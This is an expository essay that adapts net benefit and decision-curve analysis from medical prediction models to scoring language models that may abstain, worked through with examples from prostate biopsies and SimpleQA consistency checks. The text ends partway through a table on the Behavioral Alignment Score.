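Suppose a urologist takes a biopsy, a sample of tissue, from any man whose risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10%, and from no one else. Biopsies of ten men at exactly 10% risk will on average find one cancer and put nine men through an unpleasant procedure needlessly. If the urologist considers that only just worthwhile, then to the urologist missing one cancer is as bad as nine needless biopsies. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular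 markers*, call this ratio an exchange rate because it puts two kinds of harm on one scale.

The same reasoning works for any treatment. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a person whose risk is p, treatment is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, so H/B = t/(1 − t). A 10% threshold gives 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Doctors often can't put a figure on B or H, but the calculation needs only their ratio (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011, *Decision curve analysis revisited*).

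To judge a test on N people, an evaluator adds B for every sick person treated (a true positive) and subtracts H for every healthy person treated (a false positive). Dividing the total by B and by N gives the net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/N − [t/(1 − t)] × false positives/N

People who go untreated count as zero. Rousson and Zumbrunn trace this sum to the nineteenth-century American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who called it the "utility of the method". In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin made it the basis of a method for comparing prediction models.

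Vickers and colleagues give an example of 100 men with a suspicious blood test, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. Biopsying all of them finds 25 cancers and causes 75 needless biopsies. Biopsying only those with a high level of a new marker finds 22 cancers and causes 50 needless biopsies. If finding one cancer is worth nine needless biopsies, the net benefit per 100 men is 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for using the marker, so the urologist should ignore the marker. Using the marker misses 3 cancers and avoids 25 needless biopsies, so the two options break even when finding one cancer is worth 8.3 needless biopsies, which corresponds to a risk threshold of 10.7%. A doctor who would biopsy only above a 15% risk should therefore use the marker.

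### From treating to answering

For a language model, treating corresponds to answering, and having the disease corresponds to the answer being correct. True positives are then correct answers and false positives are wrong ones. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the harm weight. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering is at least as good as abstaining when p − L × (1 − p) ≥ 0, which rearranges to:

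p ≥ L/(1 + L) = t

Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), the same odds as in medicine. Adding up the values over all questions and dividing by their number gives:

net benefit = C − L × W

A harm weight L of 1 means that the model should answer whenever it is at least 50% likely to be right. A weight of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a weight of 9 raises it to 90%. The urologist's 10% threshold corresponds to a weight of 1/9, because a needless biopsy does much less harm than a missed cancer. When L = 0, the formula gives accuracy, and as L grows, it ranks systems more nearly by error rate.

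The formula uses only the answers that the model gave, so it doesn't require checking whether a withheld answer would have been right. Rousson and Zumbrunn describe a mirror-image measure, the net benefit for the untreated, which gives credit for each healthy person left untreated. In medicine, the same model scores best on both measures at any given threshold, because a prediction model can't change how many people are ill. But retraining a language model can change how many questions it would get right, so the two measures can disagree. A model that would get every question wrong, but abstained on all of them, would get a perfect score on the mirror-image measure and a more sensible net benefit of zero.

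Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the same answering rule as the best policy for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should classify only when its most likely category has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where that probability must be above 80%. In the notation used here, c = 0.2 means t = 0.8 and L = 4.

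In 2025 Adam Kalai and three colleagues proposed scoring tests of language models the same way, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Each question would state the threshold t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this scoring to train a model and notes that the training method TruthRL corresponds to L = 1.

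A test can reward abstentions instead of penalising wrong answers. Adding L to all three values and then dividing by 1 + L gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so the average score is C + t × A. Multiplying the original values by 1 − t instead gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, which keeps the penalty below 1 even at very high thresholds. He and colleagues start training with the original values and gradually move to these smaller ones, because large penalties help the model learn when to abstain but can make training unstable if kept throughout. At a given L, all three versions rank systems identically and imply the same choices between answering and abstaining. The size of the gains differs between versions, so a reported improvement of "7 points" means little unless the study also states the values.

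The answering rule assumes that p is the true probability, but a model's own estimate can be far off. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many disciplines. The models answered almost everything, even when the prompt stated a large penalty for wrong answers. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer for which the model's stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). For penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models, in several cases greatly. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points, so many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold.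 Because net benefit is calculated from actual outcomes rather than confidence estimates, it reveals the harm done when a filter applies the right threshold to the wrong probabilities.

### What each move is worth

With the outcomes valued at 1, 0 and −L, the nine possible moves have these values:

| Before the intervention | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | −(1 + L) | −1 |
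| Wrong | 1 + L | 0 | L |
| Abstention | 1 | −L | 0 |

Correcting a wrong answer is worth one correct answer more than silencing it, whatever the value of L. At L = 1, a correction is worth twice as much as a silenced error. At L = 9, the ratio is only 10 to 9, because nearly all of the gain from a correction comes from removing the wrong answer.

At L = 1, the intervention from the running example increases net benefit. Per 1,000 questions, it reduced correct answers from 600 to 535 and wrong answers from 300 to 165. Its good moves add 30 × 2 for corrected answers, 120 × 1 for wrong answers withheld and 5 × 1 for abstentions that became correct, a total of 185. Its bad moves subtract 10 × 2 for correct answers that became wrong, 90 × 1 for correct answers withheld and 5 × 1 for abstentions that became wrong, a total of 115. The result is +70 per 1,000 questions. The totals give the same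 figure, since 65 fewer correct answers and 135 fewer wrong ones make −65 + 135 = +70. Net benefit rises from 0.30 to 0.37, equivalent to answering 70 more questions correctly in every 1,000 with no additional errors.

An evaluator who is reluctant to choose a harm weight L can instead calculate the break-even weight, at which the gains and losses cancel. Here −65 + 135 × L = 0, so the break-even weight is 65/135 = 0.48, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.33. Anyone who thinks that a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good should accept the intervention. This is much easier to judge than an exact weight, which answers much of the complaint that exchange rates are subjective.

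The intervention removed 200 answers on balance, and the break-even threshold is the share of these that were correct (65, or 32.5%). For a filter that only withholds answers, the threshold is the share of withheld answers that were correct, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison of such filters gives a break-even point for each. When a filter relied on the model's raw word probabilities, 41% of the answers it withheld were correct, so it is worth using if L is above 0.69. When a filter relied on how much the meaning varied across repeated answers, the share was 15%, so it is worth using if L is above 0.18.

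The model's overall accuracy is the wrong figure to compare with the threshold, because an average can include many answers with a far lower chance of being right. In the running example, the original model was right on 66.7% of the questions it answered, which is above the threshold of a user who wants answers that are at least 60% likely to be right. At that threshold, where L = 1.5, the intervention still raises net benefit by 137.5 per 1,000, because it mostly removes the answers that were much less likely to be right.

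Break-even weights also make some earlier results easier to judge. Zhang's stricter filter for image questions caught about 915 more unanswerable questions than the permissive one but lost 290 more correct answers, so it is better on that test whenever the harm of a made-up answer is more than about 0.32 times the benefit of a correct one. In Yang and Wu's diagnostic experiment, the richer set of actions removed 2 wrong diagnoses but lost 27 correct ones. If asking for evidence and deferring both count as abstentions, the richer set has a higher net benefit only when L is above 13.5, which corresponds to requiring the system to be at least 93% sure before it diagnoses.

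### Why the totals are enough

The two calculations of +70 agree for a general reason. Let v(i) be the fixed value of outcome i, and n(i→j) the number of questions that moved from outcome i to outcome j. The sum over all moves is:

Σ n(i→j) × [v(j) − v(i)] = Σ v(j) × (total with outcome j after) − Σ v(i) × (total with outcome i before)

An intervention's score is the total value of the outcomes after it minus the total value of the outcomes before it. Two transition tables therefore have the same score if they have the same number of questions with each outcome before and after the intervention, even if different questions changed. For example, the pure filter that withholds 65 correct answers and the retraining that loses 200 correct answers but gains 135 on other questions both score +70 at L = 1.

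An evaluator can therefore calculate the change in net benefit from any study that gives the shares of correct and wrong answers before and after the intervention. The two runs don't need to use the same questions, as long as both sets are random samples from the same source.

Weighting the moves directly can reward a series of updates that ends with the original model. The simplest scheme adds one point for every move in the right direction and subtracts one for every move in the wrong direction. Suppose an update turns 100 wrong answers into abstentions, the next turns those abstentions into correct answers, and a third makes the same 100 answers wrong again. The developer gains 100 points, then another 100, then loses 100, for a net gain of 100 with no change to the model. In the reverse order, from wrong to correct to abstention and back to wrong, the total is −100. The scheme also gives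 more credit for improving an answer in two releases than for making the same improvement in one.

Only fixed outcome values prevent this. Suppose that every sequence of moves that ends where it began scores zero. Define the value of each outcome as the score for moving to it from abstention, so that abstention has the value zero. The scores for moving from abstention to wrong, from wrong to correct and from correct back to abstention must add up to zero, and so must the scores for moving from abstention to correct and back. The score for moving from wrong to correct is therefore the value of correct minus the value of wrong, and the same argument works for every other pair. So any weighting of moves that meets this condition is equivalent to a set of fixed outcome values.

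### When people relied on the old answer

Individual moves still matter, because losing something can hurt more than never having had it. A pharmacist may have built a routine around a question that a model always answered correctly. If an update makes the model abstain, the pharmacist loses the answer and also has to notice the change and find another source. A correct answer gained by someone else doesn't compensate the pharmacist. Echterhoff and colleagues' argument about users' expectations also supports this view.

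This harm is real, but it comes from the change rather than the outcome, so an evaluator can subtract it separately. Let r be the extra penalty, measured in correct answers, for each correct answer that disappears. At L = 1, the pure filter then scores 70 − 65r, the intervention in the running example 70 − 100r, and the retraining 70 − 200r. With r = 0.5, the scores are 37.5, 20 and −30, so the retraining now does more harm than good. An update followed by its reversal can score below zero, which is reasonable because it disrupted people without improving the outcome. It can never score above zero, so nobody can earn credit by making a change and then undoing it.

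The charge makes sense only when people have already used the old system, so it does not belong in a comparison of two candidates that nobody has relied on. To correct for random variation, the evaluator should charge only for losses beyond those that the unchanged model would show. Charging for every loss in the rerun example would penalise a developer who had changed nothing.

The transition table is also useful when some errors do more harm than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that lets the penalty for a rejection vary by input, and a harm weight can vary in the same way. Suppose that the 15 new wrong answers in the running example concern drug doses and have a weight of 10, while the 150 wrong answers that disappeared were about film trivia and have a weight of 1. The change is then −65 + 150 − 150 = −65, compared with +70 when every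 error had a weight of 1. The evaluator can sort the questions by seriousness and apply the formula to the totals within each group, since a single total can't show that serious errors have replaced trivial ones.

The weights in such a scheme should reflect how much damage an error would do, not how likely it is. An evaluator who gives hard questions a higher weight because the model often gets them wrong counts those errors twice, since they already make W larger. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn about a similar mistake in medicine, where an analyst counts the same bad outcome in both the probability of disease and the value of treating it.

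Even when the harms are equal, the table helps readers judge how far chance could explain a result. An intervention that moves 200 answers and one that moves 335 can have the same net benefit, but chance could more easily explain the result of the one that moves 335. The table also helps developers see how to improve an intervention. Too many withheld correct answers may call for a different confidence threshold, while newly broken answers suggest that the training damaged something.

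### When abstaining has a cost of its own

Setting the value of an abstention to zero only fixes the point from which the other two values are measured. Abstaining can still be harmful, and L must then account for that harm. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention −a and a wrong answer −h, all compared with never having asked. A user who waits for a reply, gets "I don't know" and has to look elsewhere has lost some time, so a is above zero.

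Djulbegovic and colleagues set out the general version of the threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer developed for medical treatment. It assigns a value to each combination of treated or untreated and ill or healthy. The benefit B is the difference that treatment makes to someone who is ill, and the harm H is the difference it makes to someone who is healthy. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). For a language model, answering correctly instead of abstaining gains 1 + a, and answering wrongly instead of abstaining loses h − a. The harm weight is the ratio of the two:

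L = (h − a)/(1 + a)

With h = 3 and a = 0.5, L is 2.5/1.5 = 1.67, and the model should answer when it is at least 62.5% likely to be right. An evaluator who overlooked the penalty for abstaining would use L = 3 and require 75%. The penalty makes a wrong answer less bad and a correct answer more valuable relative to abstaining, and both effects lower L.

The original values and the formula give the same result for the running example. Before the intervention, the 1,000 questions score 600 − 0.5 × 100 − 3 × 300 = −350. Afterwards they score 535 − 0.5 × 300 − 3 × 165 = −110, an improvement of 240. The formula with L = 1.67 gives −65 + 1.67 × 135 = 160 in units of 1 + a = 1.5, which is 160 × 1.5 = 240 on the original scale. On that scale, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer depends on the penalty for abstaining. If abstaining has no penalty, the intervention is worthwhile when the penalty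 for a wrong answer is above 0.48. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.5, this threshold rises to 1.22.

When abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, or worse, L is zero or negative and the model should always answer. When an abstention passes the question to somebody who can deal with it, abstaining has a positive value, so a is negative. With h = 3 and a hand-over worth half a correct answer, L rises to 3.5/0.5 = 7. This could change the view of Yang and Wu's system, which seemed to need a harm weight above 13.5. If a wrong diagnosis counts as −3, the richer set of actions is better when asking or deferring is worth at least 0.72 of a correct diagnosis. That may be realistic if a clinician can take over at once, but not if the patient has to wait weeks.

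Some interventions, such as having a second program check each answer, also take time and money on every question, even when the outcome stays the same. Vickers and colleagues handle invasive or expensive medical tests by asking how many a doctor would perform to find one case if the test were perfect. If the limit is 30 scans for one cancer, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit. An operator who would run a checking program on at most 50 questions to gain one correct answer would subtract 0.02. In the running example, this reduces the gain at L = 1 from 0.07 to 0.05 and raises the break-even harm weight from 0.48 to 0.63.

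## Decision curves: showing the result for every reader's harm weight

A hospital and a quiz website could use the same language model and reasonably set very different harm weights, so a researcher who publishes a test of that model can't choose one weight for both. The same problem arises in medicine, where two patients with equal risk may disagree about whether to have a biopsy. Vickers and Elkin solved it in *Decision curve analysis* by calculating a prediction model's net benefit at many thresholds and plotting the results, so that readers can look up the result at their own threshold. Because each threshold implies an exchange rate, the researcher doesn't have to survey anyone's preferences, and can draw the plot from the data already collected to test the model.

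### Drawing and reading the curve

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes how to draw a decision curve. The analyst chooses a threshold and supposes that everyone whose predicted risk is at least that high is treated. They count the true and false positives, calculate the net benefit, and repeat this for other thresholds. They also calculate the net benefit at each threshold for two default policies that ignore the predictions, "treat all" and "treat none". The plot has the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. The policy with the highest line at a given threshold is best for someone with that threshold.

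The line for treating nobody is flat at zero. The line for treating everybody starts at the share of people who have the disease and falls as the threshold rises, because each needless treatment counts for more. In the earlier example of 100 men, 25 of whom had aggressive cancer, this line starts at 0.25 and reaches zero at a threshold of 25%.

Without the defaults, a reader could compare two prediction models and not notice that both do harm. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) mentions a British study of the Framingham risk model, a well-established tool for predicting heart disease. At one widely used threshold, the model's net benefit was zero or negative, so doctors who treated nobody would have done at least as well.

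For a language model, the defaults become "always answer" and "always abstain". A model that answers every question and gets a share C right has a net benefit of C − L × (1 − C), which is zero when the threshold equals C. Always abstaining has a net benefit of zero at every harm weight and is the same as not using the model for those questions.

The researcher also has to choose a range of thresholds to plot, which means ruling out unreasonable thresholds without having to find the correct one. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg show how a urologist might justify a range of 5% to 20% for prostate biopsies. This urologist uses a threshold of 10%, but some colleagues would accept 6% or 7%. A threshold below 5% seems too low because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. It would also mean a biopsy for almost every 70-year-old, since their average cancer risk is about 5%, and urologists don't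 do that. Hardly any patient would refuse a biopsy if their cancer risk were above 20%.

Within that range, the marker from the earlier example has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%. A statistical model in the same illustration has the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so urologists could adopt it without first agreeing on a threshold.

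### When the cut-off moves and when it doesn't

In a medical decision curve, the threshold sets both how many needless biopsies are acceptable for each cancer found and the predicted risk above which a doctor orders a biopsy. A doctor with a 5% threshold biopsies more men than a doctor with a 20% threshold, finding more cancers but also doing more needless biopsies. The counts of true and false positives therefore change along the curve.

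If a language model has no information about its readers' harm weights, it gives all of them the same answers. The share of correct answers, C, and the share of wrong answers, W, are then constants, so the net benefit, C − L × W, is a straight line when plotted against the harm weight L. The line starts at C when L is zero and drops by W each time L rises by one. Readers can therefore draw the decision curve for any study that reports C and W, even if the study doesn't include the curve.

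The counterpart in medicine is a test with only a positive or negative result. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues treat a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%, so the same people get treated at every threshold. A tutorial from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, uses an example of 750 patients, 14% of whom have cancer, to evaluate a policy of biopsying only those with a family history of the disease. The policy has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or no one only at thresholds between about 13% and 20%. Doctors with a lower threshold should also biopsy patients without a family history, since their risk is 13%. At higher thresholds, doctors should biopsy no one, because even patients with a family history have a risk of only about 20%.

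By the same reasoning, a filter on a language model's answers is useful at thresholds between the accuracy of the answers it withholds and the accuracy of the answers it lets through. If 30% of the withheld answers and 85% of the others are correct, the filter is the best of the three policies for readers with thresholds between 30% and 85%.

A system produces a curve like those in medicine only if it becomes more cautious as L rises. This requires either a confidence value for each answer or a model that changes its behavior when the prompt states the penalty. Suppose a model gives accurate confidence values on 1,000 questions, and is 95% confident on 400 of them, 70% on 300, 40% on 200 and 10% on 100. The fixed filter withholds answers below 50% confidence, and the adapting filter withholds those below the reader's own threshold.

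| Harm weight L | Threshold | Always answer | Fixed filter | Adapting filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 600 | 562.5 | 612.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 360 | 480 | 480 |
| 4 | 80% | −600 | 150 | 300 |
| 9 | 90% | −2,200 | −400 | 200 |

The figures are net correct answers per 1,000 questions, and always abstaining scores zero in every row. The fixed filter does worse than no filter at L = 0.25 and worse than always abstaining at L = 9. Its confidence values are sound, but its cut-off is wrong for readers with those values of L. The adapting filter does better than both no filter and always abstaining in all four rows.

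That advantage depends on accurate confidence. Suppose the model claims 92% confidence on the 300 questions where it is right 70% of the time. At L = 9 the adapting filter then also lets those answers through, and its score falls from 200 to −400. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests drawing a second line that shows the highest net benefit a model could reach if someone corrected its probabilities. Here the gap between the two lines at L = 9 is 600. A developer could close it by adjusting the confidence values, without retraining the model.

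Developers who adjust confidence values need to test them on questions they didn't use for the adjustment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues show why with a prediction model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, of whom 10% have the disease. The model's predictions are worthless, but it would typically reach an AUC of about 0.70 when tested on those same patients. When there are too few cases to set some aside, they recommend splitting the data into ten parts, predicting each part with a model fitted to the other nine, and averaging the net benefit over many random splits.

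### A consistency check on four models

An experiment that Adam Kalai and colleagues published in 2026 contains enough data for a real decision curve. They gave four models of early 2026 the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, a test on which models often make up answers. They then added a consistency check. The system generates two answers to each question and withholds its answer if the two disagree, on the theory that a model tends to repeat what it knows and to vary what it invents. The figures below come from the runs with a closed rubric, in which the prompt didn't tell the model how wrong answers would count. (Kalai and colleagues also ran an open-rubric version, which did.)

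| Model | Correct and wrong, unchecked | Correct and wrong, checked | Harm weights at which the check is best | The same range as thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.61 and 0.09 | 0.5 to 6.8 | 34% to 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 and 0.44 | 0.42 and 0.14 | 0.2 to 3.0 | 19% to 75% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 and 0.47 | 0.36 and 0.15 | 0.4 to 2.4 | 29% to 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 and 0.30 | 0.34 and 0.20 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 23% to 63% |

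We calculated the wrong shares and the ranges from the published scores, which are rounded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowers the share of correct answers by 0.10 and the share of wrong ones by 0.19, so the checked model does better than the unchecked one once L exceeds 0.10/0.19 = 0.53. It does worse than silence once L exceeds 0.61/0.09 = 6.8. Rounding matters most where the differences are small. If each of Claude Opus 4.5's shares is off by up to half a percentage point, the lower end of its range could be from about 0.2 to 0.4.

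Reading the lines at four harm weights gives these net benefits:

| Model and policy | L = 0.2 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, unchecked | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, checked | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, unchecked | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.39 | −1.71 |
| GPT-5, checked | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.14 | −0.28 |
| Grok 4, unchecked | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.45 | −1.86 |
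| Grok 4, checked | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, unchecked | 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.23 | −1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, checked | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 1, the check improves all four models. At L = 0.2, it makes all four slightly worse, so a quiz website with that harm weight would do better without it. At L = 5, where a model should answer only if it is at least 83% likely to be right, the check greatly improves the other three models too, but only Gemini 3 Pro with the check does better than saying nothing. Without the default line, a developer could truthfully report that the check raised GPT-5's net benefit by 1.43 and leave out that the checked model still did more harm than good.

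The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only one third from Claude Opus 4.5. Even without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of the questions, compared with 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It may have already withheld many of the answers that would have varied, so that most of its remaining errors were ones it repeats consistently. Two matching answers are weak evidence of correctness when a model has firmly learned a false fact, because it will repeat the same error however many times it answers.

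The unchecked Claude Opus 4.5 already abstained on about a third of the questions, so it isn't a true "always answer" default, which would have to guess on those too. If 20% of those guesses were right, the check's useful range would still start at 0.3. If 40% were right, forced guessing would be the best policy up to L = 0.54, and the useful range would start there. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly everything, so its unchecked line serves well enough as the default.

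Readers with a harm weight above 6.8 need a stricter check. A system could generate five answers and require all of them to agree, which would add a straight line that starts lower and falls more slowly. Each additional level of strictness adds another line. An operator who picks the highest line at their own harm weight approximates the adapting filter, with the amount of agreement as a rough confidence value.

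### The price of a net correct answer

Stricter checks cost more to run, and the curve so far does not include this cost. Urologists have the same problem with predictions that require an extra examination. *Reporting and Interpreting Decision Curve Analysis* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2018) compared two models for deciding who should have a prostate biopsy, using data on 3,616 patients, 313 of whom had high-grade cancer. The simpler model used a blood test and a physical examination. The other added two measurements from an ultrasound probe inserted into the rectum, and increased net benefit by 0.0114.

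That is equivalent to finding 1.1 more cancers per 100 patients with no additional needless biopsies. The test tradeoff, the number of patients who must have the ultrasound for each extra cancer found, is 1 divided by 0.0114, or 88. A urologist may well find it easier to judge whether 88 ultrasounds are too many for one cancer than whether 0.0114 is a large number. Van Calster and colleagues also express the gain as one needless biopsy avoided for every 10 patients examined. This is the same improvement as 1.1 more cancers found per 100 patients, because at a 10% threshold finding one cancer is worth as much as avoiding nine needless biopsies.

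For a language model, the test tradeoff is the extra computation needed to gain the equivalent of one correct answer. The consistency check generates one extra answer per question. At L = 1, it raises Gemini 3 Pro's net benefit by 0.09, so gaining the equivalent of one correct answer takes about 11 extra answers. It takes about 4 with GPT-5 and about 14 with Claude Opus 4.5. The test tradeoff rises steeply near the ends of the useful range of L. At L = 0.6, the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's net benefit by only 0.014, so the same gain takes about 71 extra answers.

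An operator more worried about wrong answers can divide the gain in net benefit by L to express it as wrong answers avoided. At L = 2, the check adds 0.28 to Gemini 3 Pro's net benefit, which is equivalent to 0.14 fewer wrong answers per question with no loss of correct ones, or one wrong answer avoided for every 7 extra answers generated.

The check must be compared with the best alternative at each harm weight. Above L = 2.5, the unchecked Gemini 3 Pro is worse than giving no answers, so the best alternative is not to use the model, and both answers the check generates per question count as extra. At L = 5, the net benefit is 0.16, so the system generates 12.5 answers for each net correct one. Comparing it with the unchecked model would understate this figure as about 1.2.

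How many extra tests are acceptable depends on what each test involves. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* shows this with a 2022 example about patients with chest pain, some of whom need cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart. If doctors treat at a 15% risk, adding cholesterol to a simple risk model avoids one catheterization for about every 300 patients tested. That is acceptable for a quick and cheap blood test, but few doctors would order 300 MRI scans for the same result. Similarly, 71 extra answers from a language model may take very little compute when each is one line long, while 71 reviews by a human expert would be impractical for most uses.

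Operators who can state their limit can build it into the curve, as the previous section did for the checking program. Subtracting the same 0.02, now for every answer the system generates, narrows the check's useful range from 0.53–6.8 to 0.63–6.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 0.3–1.7 to 0.5–1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Convenient ranges and crossing lines

Researchers who leave the harm weight open can still bias the conclusion by choosing which range to report. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes a cancer model that helps only at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Its developers might recommend using it at those thresholds, or declare that it has net benefit "over a wide range". But doctors typically biopsy at a risk of about 10%, where this model does more harm than biopsying everyone. Researchers can avoid this error by naming the decision, then stating the reasonable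 range of thresholds, before they calculate anything.

This advice also applies to language models, where a developer has even more room to choose. The choice of horizontal axis alone can change the impression a plot gives. Claude Opus 4.5's useful range covers 40% of the width of a plot of thresholds from 0% to 100%, but only 14% of the width of a plot of harm weights from 0 to 10. The threshold axis also compresses harm weights from L = 9 to L = 99, where many medical and legal uses might belong, into the space between 90% and 99%.

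Researchers who choose a range honestly still have to use judgment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues considered thresholds of 10% to 40% plausible for prostate biopsies, while Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg chose 5% to 20% eight years later. The earlier range was for finding any prostate cancer and the later one for finding only aggressive cancer, which justifies some of the difference. A reader who disagrees with either range can look at another part of the plot, if the researchers haven't cut it off.

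Another mistake is to use the plot to choose the harm weight. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, point out that net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, so choosing the threshold at the curve's highest point gives one that is too low. For a fixed language model, the highest point is always at L = 0, where wrong answers count as harmless. Choosing the weight with the widest gap between a model and the defaults is also a mistake. With Gemini 3 Pro, the check's lead over the better default is widest at L = 2.5 because the unchecked model's net benefit falls below that of silence there, which has nothing to do with how much harm a false answer does.

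Kerr and colleagues' most serious warning is about populations in which different groups have different thresholds, which is the situation decision curves seem designed for. In their example, two models have nearly identical curves for the whole population, but one subgroup has a threshold of 0.4 and the other 0.6. At 0.6, the second model's net benefit is 0.134 in the whole population, slightly below the first model's 0.140, but it is 0.191 in the subgroup with that threshold. In the other subgroup, the second model's net benefit is 0.143, well below the first model's 0.202. The population curve doesn't show this because the second model's predictions are distributed differently in the two subgroups.

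Language models are likely to have this problem, since people with different harm weights also ask different questions. Suppose that half of the questions behind Gemini 3 Pro's checked results were trivia, with 0.70 correct and 0.04 wrong, and half were medical, with 0.52 correct and 0.14 wrong. The averages are the 0.61 and 0.09 in the table. A clinic with L = 5 would read a net benefit of 0.16 from the overall line and adopt the system, but on its own medical questions it would be 0.52 − 5 × 0.14 = −0.18. Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate curve for each group. SimpleQA's questions don't come from clinics, so the ranges above apply only to readers whose questions resemble SimpleQA's.

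When lines cross within the reasonable range, the best policy depends on the reader's harm weight. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* compares two imaginary cancer tests in a population where 12.5% have the disease. At a threshold of 5%, a test that catches 99% of cancers has a higher net benefit than one that catches 90% (0.0993 against 0.0941). At 10%, the less sensitive test is ahead (0.0736 against 0.0722). That second gap is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 people, so a doctor who chose the worse test at 10% would lose little. When lines cross, it helps to check how far apart they get on either side of the crossing.

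Medical guides tend to be strict when decision curves cross. Memorial Sloan Kettering's tutorial concludes that doctors shouldn't use family history alone to decide on biopsies, because doing so would help some patients and harm others. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* likewise judges a model by whether it has the highest net benefit across the complete range. This strictness makes sense when a new test would become routine for everyone and the existing practice is a reasonable fallback.

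A developer who applies the strict rule mechanically to a language model can end up keeping the worst option. Suppose the reasonable range of harm weights for some use is L = 1 to L = 5. GPT-5 with the consistency check fails the test because not using the model has a higher net benefit above L = 3. If the developer then drops the check but keeps the model running, they are using the unchecked version, which is worse than the checked one at every weight in that range. The curve rules out the unchecked version and leaves a choice between using the model with the check and not using it. A company can also turn the check on for customers with harm weights below 3 and withhold the product from those above 3, whereas a clinical guideline often can't divide people this way.

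Some readers will want a verdict instead of a plot. Kerr and colleagues note that if everyone concerned agrees on a harm weight, the net benefit at that weight is enough and they don't need a curve. Where there is no such agreement, journals and reviewers already accept the plot. Over 1,500 papers indexed in 2022 mentioned decision curve analysis in their abstracts. Millard and colleagues call it the primary method for assessing the clinical usefulness of prediction models, and reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI refer to it.

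A leaderboard needs one number per model even when its readers disagree about the harm weight. Averaging the curve to get that number requires further assumptions, because, as Millard and colleagues warn, net benefits at different thresholds can't be compared or added up without them. For example, Gemini 3 Pro with the check scores 0.43 at L = 2 and 0.16 at L = 5. Both scores are measured in correct answers, but a correct answer may be worth far more to the clinic at L = 5 than to the casual user at L = 2.

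## Averaging over all harm weights

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) scores each language model by averaging its net benefit over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) weights every threshold equally, which the paper proposes as the default for general-purpose models. The score is a good test of whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, but averaging still involves an implicit choice of harm weight.

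### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The model answers every question and states its confidence s, the probability it gives to the answer being correct. An imaginary reader with threshold t uses the answer if s is at least t and otherwise treats it as an abstention. As with net benefit, a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Readers with thresholds above s ignore the answer, so the average over all thresholds only needs adding up from 0 to s:

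score if correct = ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s

score if wrong = −∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A model's BAS is its average score over all questions. It can't be above 1, but it has no lower limit.

| Stated confidence | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
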